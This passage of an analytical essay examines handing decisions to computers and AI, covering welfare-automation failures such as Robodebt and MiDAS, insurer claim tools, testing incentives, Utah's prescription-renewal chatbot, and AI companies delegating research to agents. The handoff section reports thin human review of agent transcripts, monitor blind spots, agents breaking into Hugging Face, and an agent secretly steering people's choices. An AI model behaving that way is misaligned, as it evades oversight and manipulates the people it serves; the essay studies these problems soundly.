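Susienka adds that handing over serious decisions is bad for the people who do it, because they lose some of their ability to judge and to take responsibility for their society. She warns that people may not bother to become experts if they come to assume that computers will decide better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists among the field's questions whether turning decisions over to computers reduces our capacity to understand and fulfil our responsibilities.

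The office needs competent caseworkers to check the agent, hear objections and take over if the agent fails. If their skills fade, the office can no longer act on Moor's two questions. This is a stronger reason to keep caseworkers in practice than their own good, since people have given up many skills without much regret and claimants don't exist to give caseworkers practice.

Caseworkers could stay in practice by deciding some of the claims themselves. The office's figures from the expected-cost calculation can be used to estimate the effect. If caseworkers decided a random tenth of the 10,000 claims, they would wrongly refuse 18 more valid claims than the agent would and pay 10 fewer invalid ones. The office would have to decide whether the benefit to future claimants of having staff who can still do the job justifies that difference.

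### Reasons to want the computer

Moor feared that dehumanisation could come from people making decisions that computers should make, as well as from computers making decisions that people should make. He thought nonhuman decision-makers might make some of the most humane decisions.

Consistency is one reason to let a computer decide. The fairness textbook's chapter draws on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to separate two complaints that people make when they call a decision arbitrary. One is that the decider is inconsistent, so two people with the same facts get different answers because different officials handled their files. This is unfair and makes planning hard, since a claimant can't work out whether she will lose the supplement if she takes a part-time job. A program that applies fixed rules removes this problem, and people can test a language model to see how often it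 changes its answer on the same facts.

The other complaint is that there is no good reason for the rule. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent but still arbitrary, and a computer would only apply his rule faster. So consistency is a strong argument for using a computer when the rule is good, but it doesn't show that the rule is good.

Speed matters most to people who have no other income while they wait for a ruling. A Nevada referee working 35 hours a week could issue about 12 rulings at three hours each, or 420 at five minutes each. That difference could clear a backlog, and each week cut from the wait may keep someone from falling behind on rent.

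Some of the three hours presumably helped the referee get the answer right, so the agency would need to compare errors as well as times. The agency's plan to investigate whenever a referee disagrees with the tool is worrying. It could be a good way to learn from the tool's mistakes, but it also gives a busy referee a reason to agree.

Access is a related reason. Coglianese points out that some applicants wait years for government decisions, so without a computer they may get no decision for a long time. But automation can divide people into two classes. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human attention that elites keep while everyone else gets a machine, and finds it in legal services and online content moderation. The argument from access is good when a computer serves people who would otherwise have nobody, but much weaker when the computer replaces a caseworker.

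Computers can spare people painful choices as well as dull and dangerous work. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Mainz and colleagues discuss, considers tragic choices, in which someone must sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another. A doctor with one bed and two dying patients may spend years wondering whether she chose correctly. Danaher suggests that leaving such choices to a machine could reduce the moral and psychological burden.

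He and Susienka disagree here, because he wants to remove a burden that she thinks somebody should bear. Some patients might want a doctor to have agonised over the choice, while others might prefer the doctor to be fit to treat the next patient. A hospital could respect both concerns by having its doctors and the public settle the rule for allocating beds in advance, so that no one has to invent it at the bedside.

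### What people accept from machines

The evidence on public acceptance is patchy. Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. But virtual care can mean a doctor on a screen, so the survey is little help in judging how people feel about machines making decisions. Coglianese's examples suggest that people accept automated services. He mentions eBay's dispute tool and the car dealer Carvana, which advertises that its app makes selling a car easy. But these companies' customers choose to use them and can go elsewhere, while benefit claimants can't.

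Flint, Michigan, used a machine learning tool to find defective water pipes. The tool was very effective, but in 2018, under pressure from the community, the city went back to having people decide where to dig and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The residents who wanted people to decide were among those who stood to lose from the change, but they weren't necessarily irrational. A family whose house the tool ranked as low risk would see only that the diggers had gone to another street, and might have no reason to trust the people who chose the tool.

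Huq suspects that much of the unease will fade and that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to our children. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand the right to have a machine decide. Either could happen, but getting used to something doesn't make it right, just as Flint's rejection of the tool didn't make it inaccurate. Acceptance still matters, because people who distrust an office may not apply, appeal or tell it the truth. The office should therefore ask claimants what they would want, with separate questions about approvals, refusals and appeals, because the answers may well differ.

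### Putting the answer in writing

A written answer to Moor's value question should say what the computer improves, what people lose and who chose the priorities. The head of claims might write:

> We want everyone who qualifies to get the right payment on time. We count a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong payment, a weight we chose before the trial after asking claimants' groups. The agent may approve covered claims on its own. In the trial it turned down 3% of valid claims, compared with 5% for our caseworkers, and it decides on the day a claim arrives. It also paid more invalid claims than they did, which we accept. The agent may not refuse anyone. It passes the claim to a caseworker, who decides it afresh, phones the claimant and can ask a senior colleague for an exception. This is slower and costs more, but a refusal can leave someone unable to pay rent, and we think that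 person should be able to talk to whoever made the decision. Caseworkers will keep a tenth of covered claims so that they can still check the agent and replace it. I answer for its decisions, and I can switch it off.

Another office with the same test results could reasonably let the agent refuse people too, perhaps because its claimants care more about a quick answer they can appeal. The written version lets people see whether they disagree about the facts or the priorities.

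Sometimes the law requires a person to decide. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. A judge may read the score but has to reach her own decision. Huq thinks the constitutional right to a jury, as the US Supreme Court now interprets it, would probably prevent a computer from deciding the facts about a defendant's guilt.

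Many judges did worse than an algorithm in the bail study of 62 judges, so accuracy alone can't justify these limits. The case for them also has to rest on who has the authority to punish, who answers for the punishment and what a defendant deserves from the person imposing it. The limits have little effect if judges always follow the score. In the Dane County bail trial, also in Wisconsin, judges who saw a recommendation based on a score departed from it in about a quarter of cases.

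## How economic pressure keeps the questions from being asked

The head of claims could write her statement only after months of testing and talks with claimants' groups, but the office could have switched the agent on without any of that. Moor warned of "strong pressures, e.g., economic incentives, not to investigate and answer these questions", but he did so in a single sentence and didn't explain how the pressure works. Governments and companies have since provided many examples.

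### Losses that fall on someone else

Suppose the office buys a worse agent than the one it tested. Of the 9,000 valid claims the office receives each year, this agent refuses 1,350 (15%), while caseworkers refuse 450. The other figures are unchanged. The agent pays 300 invalid claims and caseworkers pay 200. Each of the 10,000 claims costs $2 to decide with the agent and $30 with a caseworker. A wrong refusal costs the claimant $1,000, and a wrong payment costs the office $500.

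| | Caseworkers | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Wrong payments | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Running costs | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $850,000 | $1,520,000 |
| Part that the office pays | $400,000 | $170,000 |

Using the agent saves the office $230,000 a year but makes everyone together $670,000 a year worse off. A manager who looks only at the office's budget will buy it.

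She also has no financial reason to test the agent properly. A test is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision, and her budget doesn't include the cost of wrong refusals. Her costs would be no higher if the agent refused 50% of valid claims instead of 15%. They might even be lower, because the office keeps the money for every supplement it wrongly refuses, a saving the table leaves out.

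The agent makes 900 more wrong refusals than the caseworkers, so charging the office about $256 for each wrong refusal, rather than the full $1,000, would cancel the saving. But the office would pay only for refusals that somebody proved wrong. If one wrongly refused claimant in twenty appeals, and all of them win, the charge would have to be about $5,100 to cancel the saving.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a real case of this kind. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, wanted to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the software took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

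Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her yearly earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and treats her as having hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the department will demand A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

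Officials had long treated such mismatches as a reason to look more closely, and they could get payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, the department left it to recipients to find payslips that might be years old, and used the average if they didn't. The department thus shifted the work of checking to people who were often poor, and treated their failure to reply as evidence of debt.

The department could easily have tested the method. It had old cases with both annual totals and payslips, so it could have run the averages on a few hundred and counted the false debts. Averaging fails when work is irregular, as it often is for people on benefits. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that the method, as the department used it, didn't produce accurate results.

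The expected savings explain much of the haste. Officials sent the proposal to ministers in February 2015, and by May it was in the budget, as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It went through Cabinet "with remarkable speed", according to the Royal Commission's overview (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was startled by how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal. In her preface (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023), she describes public servants going to great lengths to please ministers "on a quest for savings". Once the savings were in the budget, anyone who showed that the method didn't work would also have exposed a gap in the budget.

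Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2014 that raising debts this way wasn't consistent with the law. In 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The NACC calls both acts serious corrupt conduct. Moor worried that people wouldn't ask the questions, but in these two cases people asked and were misled.

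Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to many decisions by a first-tier tribunal that rejected income averaging. But the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and the department didn't challenge them at the next level, where it might have lost in public. People who won cleared their own debts, while the software kept sending the same kind of demand to others.

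The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). The Royal Commission linked it to at least three suicides. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, bringing total redress to about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled or refunded debts, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. This redress cost more than the A$1.7 billion that ministers had hoped to save.

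Taxpayers paid that bill, up to ten years later, so it was a weaker deterrent than it might seem. The NACC investigated six people and cleared four of corrupt conduct. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the other two won't be referred to prosecutors because key admissions they made to investigators aren't admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence wasn't enough. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* says it's unclear what they will suffer beyond damage to their reputations. Investigators can compel people to testify because the testimony can't then be used to convict them. This helped the public learn more about what happened but made it harder to punish.

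### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake at about the same time. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS software compared claims with employers' records. When the two didn't match, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she had stopped using after finding work. If she didn't answer within about ten days, it recorded fraud. Some mismatches came from spreading a person's earnings over a whole quarter, as Robodebt spread them over a year.

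The agency could demand four times the disputed money as a penalty, plus interest, and collect it from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed its findings, and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported the results in 2018. Software alone had decided about 40,000 fraud cases, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, though the cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, a 44% error rate suggests that staff weren't properly checking the accusations.

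The agency had cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS, so few people were left to check the system's decisions. It also profited from the errors. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $60 million within a few years. If the agency had measured the share of accusations that were false, it would have learned that it wasn't entitled to much of this income.

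The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement and hired a contractor to replace the software.

### Reviewers without time to disagree

An organisation can keep a person in the process but give her too little time to check the computer's decisions. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large American health insurer. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If it isn't, PxDx marks the claim for refusal and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. According to internal records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

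That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so in practice the list determined the decisions. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal, the same one-in-twenty rate that raised the benefits office's charge to $5,100.

Cigna disputes this. It says that PxDx is simple sorting technology that helps pay doctors faster, and that the reviews happen after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. A matching list could be accurate for cheap routine tests, perhaps more accurate than tired doctors, but if so, Cigna could test the list and defend it. The signature suggests that a doctor has used medical judgement, and the review times are strong evidence that often none had. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. He ruled on whether their allegations could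 support a claim, not on whether they were true.

Staff can also face targets that penalize them for disagreeing with the computer. naviHealth, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care an older patient would need after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's predictions, and later within 1%. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a case manager could still have given one patient an extra week, but she would have had to cut days from other patients' stays.

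Unlike automation bias, a target like this affects even a reviewer who notices the system's error, since correcting it would count against her.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide, and that doctors make coverage decisions using the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Families of patients who died sued the insurer in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because the insurer reversed more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

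Even if both figures are right, we can learn very little about the tool's accuracy from them. Out of 100,000 refusals, people would appeal 200, and 180 of those would turn out to be wrong. Nobody would check the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if wrong refusals cost the insurer money, seeing 90% of appealed refusals overturned would give it good reason to check a random sample of the rest.

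In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. As in the Cigna case, the judge did not rule on the facts. The strongest public evidence comes from a US Senate subcommittee, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Some of those refusals may have been right, and the rise alone doesn't establish that software caused it.

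### Rivals who don't wait

A company that would like to test its system may worry that a competitor won't. Suppose two firms sell competing software for deciding insurance claims, and each chooses whether to test it properly before release. The table gives their profits in millions, after subtracting expected lawsuit losses of 20 million for a firm that skips the tests.

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
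|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 10, B gets 60 |
| A skips the tests | A gets 60, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B tests, A earns 60 by skipping and 40 by testing. If B skips, A earns 30 by skipping and 10 by testing. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both skip and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had tested. A manager at A who cares about safety is in the same position, because if only her firm tested, it would lose most of its sales and B's untested product would still be on the market.

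If the expected liability of a firm that skips testing rises from 20 to 50, skipping earns 30 instead of 60 when the other firm tests, and nothing when the other firm also skips. Testing earns 40 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it is now better in both. Any expected liability above 40 would be enough. Expected liability is the chance that victims prove the harm multiplied by what they then win, so 50 could mean an even chance of losing 100 or a 5% chance of losing 1,000. If victims rarely find out what happened to them, damages that look severe may have little effect.

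The firms might also avoid the trap without a court if they compete year after year and can see whether the other tests. Suppose each firm tests as long as the other does, but skips for good after the other skips once. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 20 in the first year and loses 10 in every later year. If it values each year's profit at a share d of the profit of the year before, testing pays when:

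10 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 20

This requires d to be at least two thirds. A firm that expects to face the same rival for decades could easily meet this condition, but one that expects the current race to settle the market can't, because there may be no later years in which its rival could punish it.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that kind of race. Several teams try to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, though care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the less careful it was, the more likely a disaster is. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they dislike a rival winning, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks.

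The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that learns a rival is just behind may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. In the repeated game, though, information helps, because firms can keep their arrangement only if each can see whether the other is testing. So it would be safer for competitors to reveal what they check than how far ahead they are. Neither model is evidence that a particular industry is in such a race. In many markets, customers pay more for a tested product, and a firm that tested alone would earn much more than 10.

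### Handoff inside AI companies

AI companies are now delegating their own research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how far this has gone. The report, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, uses "handoff" to mean giving all AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies, until no person directs, does, reviews or authorises it.

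The work itself has moved furthest. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday at the company in mid-August, and the ratio had reached 5.7 by November. These ratios count how long agents run, and an agent can run all day without achieving much.

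People review very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues put the share at less than 0.01%. At Anthropic it is far lower. The company's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of them. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read at most one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and only safety review, which looks for harmful behaviour. Engineers still check code, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

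The 50 transcripts aren't a random sample. If they were, it would hardly matter that they are a tiny share of the total, because the reliability of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. Instead, AI monitors flag the transcripts, and other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, so the sample contains no evidence about what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws in the agents' work, such as code with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers, so nobody outside the companies knows how competent these final reviewers are.

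Human oversight can also be too slow. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that reads 50 a week would need almost two years to read them all. A company could presumably assign more people in an emergency, though perhaps not enough.

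Decisions have shifted from people to AI less than other work has. People still set the direction of research and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. OpenAI likewise writes that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful thing a person did was set the direction. Anthropic is considering which decisions to reserve for people but hasn't said which.

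There is little evidence that agents are ready for those decisions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents got the main research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars for computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them because of poor data, and they never fundamentally changed course after the first day. Two cases are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the AI papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, this is the kind of test needed to judge competence, and the agents failed it.

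A person who approves a decision may also have exercised less judgment than it seems. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent was secretly assigned to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option unaided, but it fits Pistillo and colleagues' expectation that managers will tend to approve what agents propose.

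The pressure to remove people comes partly from a rule about speed known as Amdahl's law. If agents do a share a of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole process runs this many times faster:

1 / (1 − a)

Automating 90% of a process makes it 10 times faster, and automating 95% makes it 20 times faster. Each time the remaining human work is halved, the speed doubles, so the last human steps are the most tempting to remove. Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. Without that wait, the sessions could finish up to five times faster.

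Companies sometimes slow down despite economic pressure. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of its possible hacking abilities. The computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% the following week. But researchers moved much of it to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total amount of such training barely fell.

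The companies are fairly open about the risk. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admits in the same document that it hasn't found a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Part of the difficulty is keeping those systems aligned with the goals people intend. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope such systems would find new ways to keep AI safe, while many safety experts fear that safety research wouldn't keep up with the systems' other abilities. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are prepared.

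Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone is the same as firm A's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's view that if one laboratory paused, the only change would be who leads. Anthropic wants a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so. The argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on, but it is also convenient, since every company can excuse its own haste by pointing to the others, and none can easily prove what the others would do. The AI blogger thezvi objects in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", because companies can sincerely not want to give AI control and still have no method for avoiding it.

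Apollo would benefit from some of its report's recommendations, because it already tests companies' monitoring systems and the report calls for independent assessors. But most of the report's figures come from the companies' own publications, and outsiders have trouble getting better ones. METR's assessment, the most extensive independent one so far, was published with most of the decisive evidence redacted. A planned check of how much computing power the company used for safety was dropped partway through.

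### Pressure in the other direction

Firms also lose money when they deploy bad systems, and they can react quickly when the losses fall on them. Zillow, an American property website, used software to estimate what houses would sell for and bought thousands of them on that basis, so it bore the loss when the estimates were wrong. In the autumn of 2021 it found that it had paid too much, wrote down the houses' value by about $300 million, closed its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff. Michigan took nearly two years to stop MiDAS, and Australia took four to stop Robodebt, though those systems' mistakes were easier to find than a wrong forecast of house prices.

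Companies can also lose money by harming outsiders, if enough people see the harm. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. Companies sometimes hold a system back before it causes such harm. In *AI #188*, thezvi reported that OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. OpenAI did release a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it presented as nearly as good.

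A company has a stronger economic incentive to test a system when failures are visible, people can trace them to the company, and the company pays for them. A car crash meets these conditions far better than a refused claim.

Some pressures also favor keeping people in charge of decisions that a computer would make better. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated healthy adults for colonoscopies. In a trial with about 1,000 patients, those sedated by the machine had less trouble with low oxygen than those sedated in the usual way by the endoscopy staff. The machine also cost far less than hiring an anaesthesiologist. Anaesthesiologists' professional groups had campaigned against it, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it.

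The anaesthesiologists stood to lose a great deal of routine work. They also had a serious objection, that a patient can slip into deeper sedation than intended and may need skilled help to keep breathing. The regulator was concerned enough about this to require that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available. The anaesthesiologists' interest was a reason to check their argument, but it didn't make the argument wrong. An insurer's interest in refusing claims should be treated the same way.

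Drivers have jobs to protect too. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills, supported by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed both. Even though jobs were at stake, it was reasonable to demand proof that the trucks were safe, because the good safety record of driverless cars on city streets is little evidence about a 36-tonne truck on a freeway. A permanent requirement would be harder to defend, because it would still apply after the trucks had been proven safe.

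Habit can be as strong as self-interest, though it is easy to mistake practical problems for habit. Doctors never took up MYCIN for routine use, even though it had done well against the specialists. One reason was that a consultation could take half an hour, because hospital records weren't on computers and the physician had to type in the answers. Even with good advice, a program that is too slow for a busy ward isn't better there than a doctor, so the doctors may have answered the value question correctly.

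Officials in public offices risk more blame for changing the existing system than for keeping it. If the head of claims introduces the good agent and it wrongly refuses 270 people, newspapers can report that a computer cut off 270 families and name the official who allowed it. If she keeps the caseworkers, they will wrongly refuse 450 people, one or two at a time, and nobody will write about it. So she may demand far stronger evidence for the agent than anyone has ever demanded for the caseworkers, whose error rate the office hadn't even measured before the trial.

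## Staged trials and legal duties to check

Utah's officials took the kind of risk that the head of claims might avoid when they announced in January 2026 that Doctronic's chatbot would renew prescriptions, a job that state law reserves for licensed clinicians. They planned to hand over the decision in stages, using the results of each to decide whether to begin the next. Because the state has published much of the paperwork, outsiders can ask Moor's two questions at each stage.

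### What Utah handed over

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test AI. Its agreement with Doctronic lets the software renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start or change a treatment, and it may renew only the 192 drugs on a list that includes ibuprofen, antidepressants and blood thinners. The list excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A video visit with one of its doctors costs $39.

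A patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the drug and dose against Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and applies clinical guidelines to her answers. It must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, or the case falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

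Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some press reports describe these stages differently from the agreement. Becker's, citing Politico, wrote that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement applies this review to the first 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to check them all.

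The list has nine classes of drug, so 250 reviews in each would total 2,250. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, many drugs would come up once or not at all. Five of the drugs prevent blood clots, and wrongly renewing one could cause serious bleeding. If requests were spread evenly over the list, about seven of the 250 would be for these five drugs. Even if all seven renewals were correct, the error rate for these drugs could still be one in three.

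Even for the whole list, 250 patients without a serious error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of such errors is below about 1.2%. At that rate, a service handling 50,000 renewals a year would make 600 serious errors. If the reviewers had still found no serious errors by the end of phase two, after 1,250 patients, the limit would fall to 0.24%, provided that they noticed every error.

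The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often the software approves a request, how often doctors agree with the software and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no pass marks for these benchmarks. For example, it doesn't specify how often doctors must agree before phase one can end, or how low that rate can fall before the pilot ends.

### What the first results show

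In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the main figures from the state's data sheet. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They found 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

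The data sheet also lists a figure of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and 97% is the share of cases in which at least one of them accepted the renewal. The 91% is the better measure of how often a doctor would have made the same decision, because second opinions sought only on doubtful cases can only raise the total. If second doctors had also looked at the renewals that the first ones accepted and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83%. The real figure would probably be higher, since doctors tend to doubt the same cases. Here, the second doctors shared about a third of the first doctors' doubts.

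Combining the published percentages also shows what happens to 100 requests, assuming that a doctor who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wouldn't renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 66 | 6 |
| Software passes the case on | 9 | 19 |

The software and the doctors agreed on 85 requests out of 100, compared with about 61 if both had approved requests at random at their actual rates. The six renewals a doctor would have held back are the safety problem, and the nine unnecessary escalations cause delays. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce the delays, but it would probably also let through more renewals a doctor would question, and the 91% would then apply to an older version of the software.

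There are several reasons to treat the 91% with caution. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the software's decisions. They saw what it had decided, which may have swayed them, and they judged each renewal by the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor wouldn't have known about it either. Agreement also doesn't measure patients' health, since a renewal that the software and the doctor both thought was fine can still harm a patient.

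The state has some evidence about harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed the disagreements between its software and its doctors and rated them no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers who tried to trick the software found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. But Doctronic has to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell the service that renewed her prescription.

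Doctronic's proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders are among the study's authors. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old drug is no longer safe. The study's result is not evidence of skill at the second task, just as DENDRAL's skill with some families of molecules was not evidence of skill with others.

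### Whether it is better than the doctors

Oskowitz told Politico that the software is "infinitely safer than a human doctor." Nobody has tested this claim for renewals, because nobody has measured how often doctors make mistakes when they renew prescriptions in the usual way.

The state's best argument is that the usual way of refilling prescriptions isn't very careful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician gives each request in a queue of refills a limited look. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can also give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. Critics wanted Doctronic to see each patient's full medical record, and the office replied that this would hold the software to a higher standard than several existing ways of getting a refill.

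This is the right kind of comparison, but the office concedes it has little precise data on how closely clinicians look at each request. It also admits that emergency doctors can examine the patient and that a local pharmacist may know her. Long-term records matter most for chronic diseases, the conditions the pilot covers.

The office decided not to require Doctronic to obtain patients' records. It proposed that the company recommend that patients share them, or offer a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if a patient declines both. A strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office added that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most.

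That last reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. The office's examples of what a record adds are kidney tests for people on metformin, liver tests for people on statins, and thyroid tests. The list includes metformin, five statins and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug. The office recommended removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. It also wanted recent laboratory results on file before the software could renew three drugs that prevent clots, and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. These changes are sensible, but they came four months after the launch, in response to public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

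The possible benefit is large. Researchers have linked about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, a share that includes people who can't afford the medicine. A $4 renewal mainly helps those in this group whose prescriptions have run out.

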